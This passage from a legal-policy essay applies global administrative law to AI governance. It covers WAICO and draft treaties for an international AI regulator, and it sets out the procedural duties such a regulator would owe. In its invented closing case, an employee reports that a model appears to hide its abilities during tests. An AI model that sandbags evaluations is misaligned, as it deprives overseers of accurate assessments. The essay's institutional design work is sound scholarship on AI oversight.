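5. A body that looks legitimate comes under less pressure to accept deeper reform.
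6. The four duties therefore help to preserve an unjust order.

Members of the programme know this criticism well. Kingsbury and Donaldson (2012), in *Global Administrative Law*, report the charge that focusing on process means accepting existing inequalities and settling for small reforms.

The legitimacy objection depends mostly on the claim that the procedures seldom change decisions in favour of weaker people. If they often do, a body that adopts them deserves at least some of the legitimacy it gains. Procedures that rarely help weaker people may be a waste of effort, but they are harmful only if they also mislead people about the body or weaken demand for reform.

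The founders of GAL do not really dispute that global regulation is biased. Stewart (2014), in *Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, describes the bias almost as severely as Chimni does, though without the theory of class. He calls it "disregard", meaning the failure of global decision makers to weigh the interests of people they affect but do not answer to. He finds it in the decisions of specialised bodies, which respond to powerful states and well-organised industries and neglect weaker groups. He also finds it in the overall pattern of regulation, where the strongest international regimes serve dominant states and companies, while those meant to protect vulnerable people are often weak or absent.

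One of his examples is the sanctions on Al-Barakaat, a Somali company that people abroad used to send money home. When the Security Council listed it, tens of thousands of Somalis lost access to money from their relatives, and small businesses closed. The right of review that listed people later won would have done little for these families, who were not on the list and needed someone on the committee to consider them before it acted.

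In another example, a trial in Thailand funded by the American government, researchers gave some pregnant women with HIV a placebo, although drugs were known to reduce the risk of passing the virus to their babies. Regulators and some bioethicists considered placebos acceptable where patients would otherwise have had no treatment, but most bioethicists disagreed. A standard-setter could consult drug companies and regulators at length about such trials without hearing from anyone like these women.

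Disregard is a better measure of success than the number of procedures a body has adopted, because it depends on whether decision makers considered the people concerned. It also reveals a limit of GAL, since the four duties apply to a regulator that already exists and cannot help people whom no international regime protects. On that point, Stewart's account supports Chimni's demand for changes in the substance of international law.

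In 2020 Kingsbury also conceded that GAL could turn out to be window dressing for unjust arrangements or a useful tool for people with little power, and that the result depended partly on struggles in each case. Progressive campaigners had used the procedures effectively in some programmes, but in many others they had failed or had never become involved. This concession weakens the GAL programme's general claim, because nobody can recommend the procedures as a cure for inequality without asking who will use them.

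Chimni has moved some way in the other direction. Even in 2005 he welcomed the emergence of GAL and set out seven conditions under which it could help people resist. They included substantive law that already favoured the people affected, money and technical help for poor countries and campaign groups, an international treaty on access to information, and active social movements. In a 2017 book, which Kingsbury quotes, he called GAL only a partial approach to international law but listed adherence to it among the aims of his own, much more radical programme. The South African finance minister Trevor Manuel, who had represented a developing country in several of these institutions, was more enthusiastic, and told a conference in 2008 that GAL was "an idea whose time has come". The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much the duties can achieve without changes to the rules and institutions.

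### Whether procedure changes decisions

The most hopeful case in Chimni's article is the UN refugee agency, which decides in many countries whether a person is a refugee. In 2001 it received about 66,000 individual claims, more than the United States, and handled them in at least 60 countries. A wrong refusal could lead to detention, torture or death. Yet in October 2004 a group of non-governmental organisations complained that the agency used secret evidence and untrained interpreters, denied applicants a lawyer, gave rejected applicants no reasons and offered no independent appeal.

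Academics had been making similar criticisms since at least 1999. The agency promised to improve, and in September 2005 it published comprehensive procedural standards for the first time. In them it recognised the importance of legal aid, greater transparency and giving reasons for refusals. But it continued to use secret evidence and did not create an independent appeals body, which it said it lacked the resources for. Critics replied that a government could use the same excuse.

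The campaigners won changes to the agency's rules, though these did not necessarily protect more refugees. Chimni persuasively explains why they got that far. Refugee law already existed to protect the applicant, so a fairer procedure helped officials fulfil that purpose. The effect of a procedure depends heavily on the rule it serves, and in *Shrimp-Turtle* a fairer procedure helped the United States apply a measure that the exporters opposed altogether.

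Whether procedure helps the weak also depends on whether it gives anyone control over the result. Sanctions law did little to favour suspected terrorists, yet most petitions that completed the Ombudsperson's procedure succeeded. Some of those people might have come off the list anyway, but before 2011 a single hostile government could have prevented it. Codex gives every member the same chance to comment but does not require its committees to respond, and there is much less evidence that weaker participants change its decisions. So the claim that procedure seldom helps the weak is plausible for a right to comment, but considerably less so for review by someone whose findings take effect unless others unite to stop them.

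These examples may make GAL look somewhat more effective than it is. Scholars and campaigners write about regulators that have attracted lawsuits or protests, and those regulators are under the most pressure to give way. A body that consults people and then ignores them is less likely to become a well-known case.

### Whether procedure buys legitimacy

The claim that procedures make a body look legitimate, whatever it decides, is about what people believe. A researcher could test it by describing the same decision to two groups and telling only one that the body had consulted widely. Chimni infers the effect from the way power works rather than from such an experiment, and his inference is reasonable but not conclusive.

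A factory fire in Pakistan shows how outside approval might do harm. In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi killed nearly three hundred workers. The windows were barred and only one exit was open. Less than a month earlier, the factory had been certified under a well-known private standard for decent workplaces, which required effective steps to prevent accidents. Barak-Erez and Perez ask whether the Pakistani authorities had in effect left safety at the factory to the organisation behind the certificate. If they had, its approval made the workers less safe. The certificate covered working conditions, not the four duties, but a reputation for consulting people and explaining decisions could also make outsiders less watchful.

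Partial reforms have not easily satisfied critics of international bodies. After the refugee agency published its standards, non-governmental organisations welcomed them but kept demanding an independent appeal. The EU's General Court was not satisfied with the newly created Ombudsperson in 2010. In both cases the reform gave critics a clearer idea of what was still missing. But these critics were experts with a professional interest. Members of the public who hear only that a body has "consulted stakeholders" may be easier to reassure.

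In the years after 2005, more international institutions had adopted these procedures than ever before, yet by about 2015 "global governance" had become a term of abuse in many countries. This decline in support suggests that the procedures gave such bodies only limited protection from public hostility. Support might have fallen further without them, however, and few voters can have known about comment periods at the Basel Committee.

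### The loss of political support since 2015

Some of the hostility came from the complaints that Chimni had made. In Kingsbury's account, people had come to associate global governance with American interests, rule by experts, the circumvention of democratic states, rising inequality and the failure to deal with the gravest global risks. But the politicians who benefited most from this anger did not propose to share power with poorer countries. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 against the Trans-Pacific Partnership and other trade agreements, and as president he took the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Jair Bolsonaro used similar language in Brazil, and nationalist leaders in several EU countries questioned European integration.

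The most direct loss for GAL was the WTO's Appellate Body, which had decided *Shrimp-Turtle*. The United States began obstructing appointments to it under Barack Obama and continued under Donald Trump, and since December 2019 it has had too few members to hear an appeal. A country facing an import ban like the one in *Shrimp-Turtle* could win before a WTO panel today, but the losing government could block the ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

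Many countries have also tightened restrictions on international campaign groups and on foreign funding for local ones. Chimni's hopes depend on such groups to take up the cause of people who cannot use the procedures alone. Kingsbury adds that international economic law increasingly protects foreign companies that invest for profit but does not protect foreign charities. Since companies already make the best use of consultation, restricting campaign groups will make participation more unequal, even where the right to comment stays the same.

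China's leaders still use the term "global governance", an exception to the general silence about it. Kingsbury notes that they mean something different by it and are confident that states will keep control of policy. Their version leaves less room for the individuals, firms and campaign groups that GAL gives a voice. He also observes that private regulators have taken on more of the work because governments have found it hard to create new public institutions, and whether GAL applies to these regulators is still an open question.

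By 2026 international bodies were under financial as well as political pressure. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and, for a second time, the Paris agreement. Cash shortages had also disrupted the sanctions Ombudsperson's work and threatened the OPCW's. An organisation that is struggling to pay its inspectors may well cut spending on hearings, translations and independent reviewers first, without ever deciding to abandon the duties that require them.

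The decline also weakens Chimni's objection. In 2005 he could reasonably fear that modest procedural reforms would replace more radical ones, because international institutions were growing and large protest movements wanted to transform them. Kingsbury argued in 2020 that GAL was not displacing any other promising strategy. That reply is still fair, because the governments now putting the most pressure on these bodies want to leave them or pay less, and show no interest in giving poorer countries more power within them.

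## The World AI Cooperation Organization: a founding agreement measured against the four duties

China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) while the United States was leaving international bodies or falling behind on its contributions to them. WAICO is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, with 38 founding members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. In November 2026 China was still working to get it running. Its backers talk about training, wider access to AI and common technical standards, and much less about telling anyone what to do. This makes it an awkward case for global administrative law, which developed around bodies that freeze bank accounts or decide who may race.

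### From proposal to ratification

The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, according to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*'s *More Than 25 Countries Agree to Create an Organisation for Cooperation in AI* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia and ten African states, among them South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing.

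Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, as CCTV News's *More Countries Sign the Agreement* (2026) reported. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, so at least one more had joined. None of the 37 that the Russian and Chinese press named belongs to the G7 or the European Union.

The figure of 38 counts signatures. Under most treaties of this kind, a state is bound only once it has also ratified or accepted the text. China ratified first, on 6 November, by a vote of its legislature's standing committee, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Kazakov (2026) reported in *Agreement on a World Organisation for Cooperation on AI Accepted* that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China's government. This suggests that China is the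 depositary, the government that keeps the official record of who has joined.

A founding treaty normally takes effect after a set number of states have ratified it. The Chinese and Russian announcements do not give that number, so these two ratifications could be most of what the organisation needs or only a small part. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that China would keep working to turn the organisation into a functioning body, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, but he gave no date (Cao and Sun, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to the World AI Cooperation Organization*).

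### What officials have said about the agreement

The fullest official summary of the agreement, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), is three sentences long. It describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO's members want to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". They are to work by "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits".

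Russian officials said the organisation's main functions include bringing technical standards closer together, promoting systems that work with one another, and encouraging open-source development, according to Prime's *Russia Among the Founders of the World AI Organisation* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an English version from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, describes the first two functions more strongly, as "harmonizing technical standards" and "ensuring interoperability". The difference matters because a body that harmonises standards has to choose between them, and some countries' companies will have built their products to a standard it rejects.

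None of these accounts reproduces the agreement's articles, and the Chinese ratification decision, which *Beijing Daily*'s *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement* (2026) printed in full, is a single sentence. None of these sources describes the organisation's organs, voting rules, observers, publication policy, dispute procedure or immunities. A three-sentence summary would omit these details whether or not the agreement covered them, so their omission does not show that the agreement lacks such clauses.

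The official accounts provide very little evidence about the four duties. They provide the most on participation, because China says it welcomes more members and consultation is one of the stated principles. But the phrase about consultation is standard in Chinese diplomacy, where it usually refers to governments. The accounts don't indicate whether companies, researchers or people who use AI systems could comment on a draft. They provide no evidence about transparency, reasons or review.

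Voting rules can matter a great deal, even among friendly governments. Codex adopted its limits on ractopamine by a margin of two votes, and José Bustani lost his post at the chemical weapons inspectorate partly because of how its members counted abstentions. If WAICO's members decide everything by consensus, even the smallest can hold up a standard it dislikes, provided it can afford to send a delegate to the meeting.

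The word "independent" fairly clearly means that WAICO is not part of the UN, so the 1946 convention that blocked the Haitian cholera victims' lawsuit does not cover it. Any immunity from lawsuits would have to come from the founding agreement, a separate agreement with China as the host, or national law. A procedure for settling outsiders' claims could also be in a separate document, so even the full text of the founding agreement might not show whether an injured person has anywhere to bring a claim.

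### The study of fifteen instruments

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to place the organisation among its rivals. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They chose fifteen prominent AI governance instruments, including treaties, declarations and one statute, to represent Western, UN, regional and Chinese-led efforts. They used public documents to code each instrument by who may join, how much formal organisation it has, and what it emphasises.

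For the last of these they scored the emphasis on each of several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A body scores from 0 to 5 for formalisation, with one point each for a published charter, a permanent secretariat, its own budget, voting rules and a clear list of members. Breadth scores run from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to every state. The table gives eight of the fifteen results.

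| Instrument or body | Who may join | Breadth | Orientation | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Any state | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | A club of emerging economies | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN AI panel and dialogue | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
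| Global Partnership on AI | States that share its values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that share its values | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | One region | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO was designed to fill a gap, arguing that no existing multilateral body combines membership open to any state, no test of political values and an agenda built around development. In June 2026 WAICO had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. Guey and colleagues rank it lowest for formalisation, although their scores tie it with the BRICS statement and the 2023 initiative, neither of which was meant to be an organisation.

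The finding about the empty place is less secure than it looks. UNESCO's recommendation is just as open and has the same top score for attention to the global divide. Its orientation score is half a point, the smallest step the coding allows, below that of the 2023 initiative, which the study puts in the same region as WAICO. A second reader who scored one principle differently could therefore put UNESCO there too, and the study reports no formal test of agreement between coders. The index also has three terms on one side and two on the other, so a document that fully stressed all five principles would score +1, not zero.

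The formalisation score was fair in June but is now out of date. The signing gave WAICO a founding agreement and a list of founders, so the same coders would probably rate it higher today. Even a perfect score would reveal little about accountability, because the study measured whether an organisation can act, while the four duties concern how it treats the people it acts on. The UN Security Council would have earned all five points in 2001, when its sanctions committee was listing people without telling them why.

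Guey and colleagues also made three predictions about membership. They expected members to come mainly from developing countries that Western-led bodies had left out, and the list of founders fits this so far. They expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly rich countries launched in 2020. Only three of the 38 founders, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, had joined both. Finally, they expected the founding arrangements to set no political condition for membership. China's open invitation fits this, but only the agreement's clause on admission could confirm it.

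### Supporters and sceptics

Supporters argue mainly that developing countries need more representation. *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper *Economic Daily*, argues that these countries have far too little say in how the world governs AI and that existing efforts are badly fragmented. The complaint about representation is well founded. None of the eight Western or like-minded instruments in the June study made the global divide a central concern, and poor countries rarely attend Codex meetings even though the rules treat everyone equally. Fragmentation is a weaker reason for founding another organisation, which could add to the problem.

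Some members also have commercial reasons. Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, said that his country wanted transparent rules for technologies that operate across borders, and that taking part would help to promote Russian products in foreign markets. This is not unusual, since food exporters join Codex committees for the same reason, but it means that an organisation for development may also become a place where suppliers compete for customers.

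The sceptics wrote before the agreement existed. Guey and colleagues cite Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and a *Nature* editorial as sources for the open questions of who would pay, who would decide, and how a body open to everyone could make effective rules. Basu also saw the proposal as part of a Chinese effort to shape global norms around state sovereignty. *Nature* was not hostile, and used its editorial's title to urge other countries to engage with China on AI governance.

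Who funds WAICO may matter most. If China provides most of the organisation's money as well as its headquarters, its head will have reason to avoid offending Beijing, however independent the agreement makes the post. The head of the chemical weapons inspectorate has the same reason to avoid offending Washington. A published budget with fixed shares for each member would reduce this problem for WAICO but not remove it.

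An emphasis on sovereignty creates a different problem. Including more governments helps reduce what Richard Stewart calls disregard, because ministers from Lesotho or Laos can speak for interests that richer countries overlook, but it does much less for people whose own governments ignore them. Belarus, Myanmar and Iran are among the founders, and a dissident in any of them could hardly rely on the government to object to a surveillance system. People on the Security Council's sanctions list faced the same obstacle in 2002, when they could ask for removal only through a state.

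### How much procedure a helper needs

A body that offers help and gives no orders needs less procedure than the Security Council, because a government that dislikes a training course can decline it. A formal hearing before each workshop would waste money that the organisation could spend on teaching. Kingsbury's warning about the burden of unnecessary safeguards applies especially to a new body whose poorest members have few officials to spare.

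Guey and colleagues think that developing countries will most likely use WAICO to agree on a common position before they go to larger forums. If they are right, WAICO will have very few duties to outsiders. Its members would still need fair rules among themselves, because otherwise the common position may just be the largest member's.

However, help can harm people, and often they are not the ones who accepted it. The World Bank's Inspection Panel exists because projects that governments wanted had harmed people living nearby. The cholera in Haiti came from a mission sent to assist the country. WAICO might help a ministry install software that decides who receives welfare payments. If the software wrongly cut people off, they would need someone to complain to, and the ministry and WAICO could each blame the other. An office that accepts complaints from individuals would be a modest answer,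 provided it could at least suspend WAICO's part in a project.

If the organisation hands out scarce computing time or grants, it will also have to choose who gets them. A university that is turned down loses something of value, even though it had no right to it. In most such cases, it would be enough for the organisation to publish its criteria and give a short written reason. This would also protect the staff who make the decisions from governments that expect a favour.

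Setting technical standards is the function most likely to take WAICO beyond its described role as a helper. Codex standards gained their legal weight from a trade agreement that Codex did not write, and WAICO's standards could gain weight in a similar way. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their own rules on relevant international standards in most cases, and it counts a body as international only if the relevant bodies of all WTO members may join. WAICO's open membership would help it qualify, but it would also need to be recognised for its work on standards, and it has not yet done any.

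Some AI standards need more care than others. A common format for describing a model's training data is largely a coordination problem, and most countries would be content with any sensible choice. But setting a low minimum accuracy for police face recognition would save suppliers and police forces money while harming the people the system misidentifies. For a standard of that kind, the organisation should publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and answer the main objections in writing. This would cost little compared with running a headquarters, and it would be much easier to agree on now than after companies had built products around the organisation's first standards.

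A regulator that could order a developer to stop training a model would need much more than this, starting with someone able to overrule its decisions.

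## Writing the four duties into the charter of an international AI regulator

No international body can yet order a company to stop training an AI model, though people have been proposing one since at least 2023. Their proposals usually describe the regulator's powers in some detail, but its duties to the people it regulates in much less. The founding states could write both into the charter, so that the duties bind the agency from its first day. By contrast, people on the Security Council's sanctions list waited about a decade for an effective right of review.

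### Proposals for a regulator

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Anka Reuel called for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI". In The Regulatory Review's *A Global Administrative Law for an Era of AI*, José Ignacio Hernández, a Venezuelan professor of administrative law, proposed three steps towards such an agency. Lawyers would first compare national systems and collect the principles they share, such as transparency, reason-giving, due process and proportionality. Governments and civil society would then cooperate through non-binding instruments. Finally, states would create an agency that could make rules and decide cases.

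This is a sensible order, because the founders would agree on the principles before anyone held power. But Hernández doesn't explain who would review the agency's decisions, and without a reviewer the agency would follow his principles only if it chose to. He also concedes that the agency would depend on treaties, and so on governments' ability to coordinate, which he thinks is weaker in parts of the Global South.

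*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible work among four institutions. A commission would build scientific agreement about AI's risks and opportunities, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. A public-private partnership would give poorer societies access to advanced systems. A joint research project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would work on safety. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.

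The first three bodies would mostly advise or help, so light procedures would be enough. The governance organisation would need all four duties in a strong form, especially if it also controlled inputs such as chips, which Ho and colleagues treat as a possibility for later. They list its main difficulties as persuading states to join, keeping up with the technology and keeping its scope appropriate, but the list should also include accountability to developers and the public.

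One binding treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's framework convention, but it does not create a regulator. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects it to have limited effect, partly because it exempts most private-sector activity. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested that the UN explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. He also thought the world might need an institution with some of the functions of the nuclear inspectorate and the UN's telecommunications agency (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). That same week more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, in favour of binding international oversight of the most advanced models. A framework convention usually sets out principles and institutions first and leaves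 the details to later agreements, so it would be a natural place to put the four duties.

### Two draft treaties

Two proposals include draft treaty text. Both come from people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it under present conditions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up an International Superintelligence Agency. Its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reworked much of the same text into an agreement that the United States and China would begin and other countries could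 join. When a conference published it in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist.

Both drafts measure a training run by its number of arithmetic operations. They ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, with some exceptions, and require supervision of those above 10²². Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips at full speed would reach 10²² operations in just over a week, so the rules would apply to some universities and small companies as well as to the largest developers.

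| Question | Agency draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council | The five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| How the council decides | By majority, but two-thirds to appoint or recall the head | By consensus |
| How a supervised run gets permission | Automatically after 30 days, unless the agency takes more time | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
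| Who sees information about a declared run | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Appeals in the training article | Governments may appeal excessive delays to the head or the council | None |

In both drafts, if monitoring shows worrying capabilities, the regulator's staff can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, until they think it safe. The training articles do not require them to give the developer reasons. The US–China draft requires inspectors to put approvals in writing, but not refusals. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows only governments to appeal, and only over delay. The appeal goes to the agency's own head or council.

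The US–China draft has a separate article on disputes, but again only governments can bring them. The accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and respond within five days, and the council may then step in. A developer would have to persuade its own government to complain, and if the developer were American or Chinese, that government would also be one of the two judges. Trade secrets would be unevenly protected too. The technical body must protect them, but must also give the United States and China all the information it holds, without filtering. A French company would therefore have to trust two governments whose own companies compete with it.

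The US–China draft requires a fuller explanation from a state that attacks a data centre than from an official who pauses a training run. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, a member may take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. The council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate, but it works by consensus, so either superpower could probably block a finding against itself. Another clause presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so even a developer who had only miscounted its operations would start under that presumption.

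Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the chemical weapons treaty but reversed its rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The US–China draft requires consensus for an inspection, so either country could veto one on its own territory. The agency draft's majority vote is a better safeguard against cheating by a powerful state.

### The Aarhus Convention

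States have already accepted duties like these by treaty. The Aarhus Convention, which took effect in 2001, gives the public three groups of rights in environmental matters. First, anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority may refuse only on listed grounds. Second, people may comment on decisions such as permits for power stations while the options are still open. Third, they may go to a court or another independent body if an authority withholds information, mishandles a permit or breaks environmental law. Kingsbury notes that environmental advocates pushed for these duties, and for some international supervision of them, because they expected the duties to help the environment.

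A Compliance Committee of independent experts provides the supervision. Governments can complain to it about one another, and any member of the public or any organisation can also complain, without showing that the breach harmed them. The committee publishes findings and recommendations, which the parties to the convention then decide whether to endorse, but it cannot annul anything.

In 2008 ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, complained to the committee about the European Union, which is itself a party. The EU's highest court had held since 1963 that a private person could challenge a general measure only if it affected them in a way that set them apart from everyone else. This made it harder to sue over a measure the more people it harmed. The EU had created an internal review for environmental groups, but it covered only decisions about particular cases. In 2017 the committee found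 the EU in breach. The EU resisted the finding at that year's meeting of the parties, which postponed a decision. In October 2021 the EU adopted Regulation 2021/1767, which lets environmental groups seek review of general measures as well. Since 2023, 4,000 members of the public from at least five member states have also been able to seek review together.

This is a useful precedent for an AI agency because a private group used a treaty to change the procedures of a body above the state. But such changes can be slow, and this one took nearly thirteen years. Neither the United States nor China has joined the convention, so the precedent is not evidence that the countries with the most advanced AI would accept similar duties.

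### Limits, publication and comment

The charter should contain a closed list of the agency's powers that only the member states can extend. The EU's institutions work under such a limit, and its courts annul acts that exceed it. The US–China draft is looser and lets the technical body elaborate what counts as a dangerous activity. Scher and colleagues defend broad definitions because a narrow one would encourage researchers to look for methods that fall outside it. They also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. A closed list would sometimes leave the agency unable to act on a new technique until governments met. To reduce this delay, the charter could let the agency extend a rule to a new technique for 90 days, after which the extension would lapse unless the members adopted it.

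The agency should publish by default, with a short list of exceptions for trade secrets, confidential sources, planned inspections and details that would help someone build a dangerous system. The Aarhus Convention has a helpful rule that authorities may not use commercial secrecy to withhold information on emissions that matters for protecting the environment. For AI, the equivalent information would be the results of safety tests on systems already in public use. Companies would lose some privacy, and someone trying to evade the rules could learn from the published material what inspectors tend to miss. The agency could reduce that second risk by publishing its conclusions without its test methods.

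General rules should go through notice and comment, as in the United States, with perhaps 60 days for comments. Requiring the regulator to answer the comments would go further than Codex does. These duties are especially necessary because the limits on computing would have to change often. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability each year to a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 10²² within roughly four years to have the same effect. The ban would then apply from the level at which supervision originally began, and would reach laboratories that nobody had consulted about the treaty.

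A developer who reads that a lower limit is coming may hurry to finish a large run before it takes effect. Both drafts therefore let the head change certain limits at once if delay would endanger security, but the change lasts only 30 days without the council's approval. This exception is reasonable, and American law similarly lets agencies skip advance notice for good cause. The charter should require the agency to take comments during those 30 days and should bar the head from issuing the same change again when they end.

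### Reasons, review and standing

A developer who receives an order needs to know at least which run it concerns, which rule the agency thinks that run broke and what would end the order. The agency could provide this within 24 hours and a full explanation within two weeks. In *Kadi*, the European Court of Justice set a workable standard for secret cases by requiring at least one specific reason supported by evidence. The main drawback is that reasons can expose a source or show a developer how to avoid detection next time, so the agency would have to spend staff time editing the versions it gives the developer and the public. The reviewer's full version should include the objections of any inspector who disagreed, as the dispute over Douma suggests. Both drafts protect people who report violations, and *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would require governments to offer them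 asylum, but an inspector who thinks the agency has wrongly accused a developer might not qualify for these protections.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains the closest precedent for an independent reviewer. It created the International Seabed Authority, which contracts with companies to explore for minerals beyond national waters and can issue emergency orders suspending their work to prevent serious environmental harm. A company with a contract can take the Authority before a chamber of international judges. The judges can decide whether the Authority exceeded or misused its powers in a particular case, and they can hear claims for damages, but they may not replace its discretion with their own or strike down its general rules. Companies have made little use of the chamber, so it is better evidence of what states will agree to than of how such review works in practice.

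An AI agency could have a similar panel, with power to annul orders. Its members should serve single fixed terms on a protected budget, which the sanctions Ombudsperson lacks. Neither the agency nor the developers should control appointments, an issue that is disputed in sports arbitration. If the founders refused to make the panel's decisions final, they could borrow the Security Council's 2011 rule and let a decision stand unless every council member voted to overturn it. On a council of the United States and China, an order that the panel had rejected would then survive only if both governments voted to keep it.

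A review panel's mistakes could also do more harm here than in the sanctions cases. Wrongly removing a name from a sanctions list may let one person reach his money, but wrongly allowing a training run to restart could, if MIRI is right, contribute to a catastrophe. The panel should therefore be strict about whether the agency followed its procedure and had evidence, and more cautious about replacing the agency's scientific judgement, even though this would leave some errors uncorrected.

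The rules on who may bring a complaint will affect what the agency does. If only developers have standing, they will complain only that the agency was too harsh, and its lawyers will learn to be lenient. People who live with the risks should be able to complain that it approved a dangerous training run or ignored a warning. A charter could follow the EU and accept these complaints from established organisations or from several thousand people in several countries. Individual researchers need standing as well. Under Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency would place auditors inside selected organisations to look for forbidden research, and a scientist could lose their career because of an auditor's report. Wider standing would bring more cases, including some from developers who only want to delay a competitor, so the panel would need the power to dismiss weak claims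 quickly.

### Interim relief, immunity and the agency's head

A right of appeal does little for a developer if the panel takes a year to rule. In the EU, challenging a measure does not automatically suspend it, but a judge can suspend it if the case looks arguable, the harm is urgent and the balance of interests favours a pause. The same rule would suit an order to stop training. A developer can normally save a copy of a half-trained model, called a checkpoint, and resume from it later, so a developer who is wrongly stopped mostly loses time and money. An appeal against an order to delete a model or destroy chips should suspend the order until the panel has ruled. Inspectors would have to guard the model in the meantime, because someone could steal it.

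The agency could reasonably have immunity in national courts, as the UN does, but the charter should make that immunity conditional on the panel being open to claims for damages. American judges found no such condition in the UN's 1946 convention when Haiti's cholera victims sued. The EU treaties require the EU to pay for damage its institutions cause, so an international body can accept liability without submitting to every national court. Member states would bear the cost, and officials afraid of large awards might hesitate to stop a dangerous run. A cap on damages, except for gross negligence, would help with both problems.

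The head of the agency needs more protection than either draft gives. Both set a four-year term, renewable once, and let the council recall the head, but neither specifies grounds for recall. The agency draft requires a two-thirds vote for recall but doesn't specify whether that means two-thirds of all 15 members or of those present. If only the minimum of ten attended, seven states might be enough. The head of the chemical weapons inspectorate lost his post under this kind of counting rule. In the US–China draft, neither government could remove the head alone, but either could refuse a second term, which gives the head a reason to please both for four years. Council members also pay the whole regular budget, so at first the agency would depend on two governments for its money.

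The European Central Bank has a better model. Members of its executive board serve one eight-year term, and only the EU's Court of Justice can retire them early, for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job. An AI agency could use a single six-year term and require a finding by the independent panel before any vote on removal. States would sometimes have to keep a mediocre head, but the shorter term would limit how long they waited for a replacement.

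### An invented case

The company, evidence and events in this example are invented. Tern, a developer with 200 employees, is three weeks into a training run that the agency approved. On Monday a member government gives the agency an intercepted message suggesting that Tern's engineers are using a forbidden technique. An employee separately reports that the model seems to hide some of its abilities during tests. The agency orders Tern to stop by Wednesday. Tern thinks both reports are wrong, and its idle chips will cost it $1 million a day.

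On Tuesday Tern receives two pages that name the suspected technique and describe the kind of test, but leave out the message and the employee's name. Tern saves a checkpoint, stops on Wednesday and asks the panel to suspend the order. By Friday a judge on call has refused because continuing might do irreversible harm, but she lets Tern test the saved copy with inspectors in the room.

Tern cannot see the message, so the panel appoints a lawyer with security clearance to read it and argue on Tern's behalf. Britain has used such special advocates since 1997 in cases about deporting people on security grounds. They can challenge secret evidence but normally may not discuss it with the person they represent, which makes it hard to discover an innocent explanation. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that suspects must at least learn enough about the allegations to give their advocate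 useful instructions. Here the two pages give Tern enough information to tell its advocate that it tried the technique the previous year in an authorised experiment, and the advocate sees that the message dates from then.

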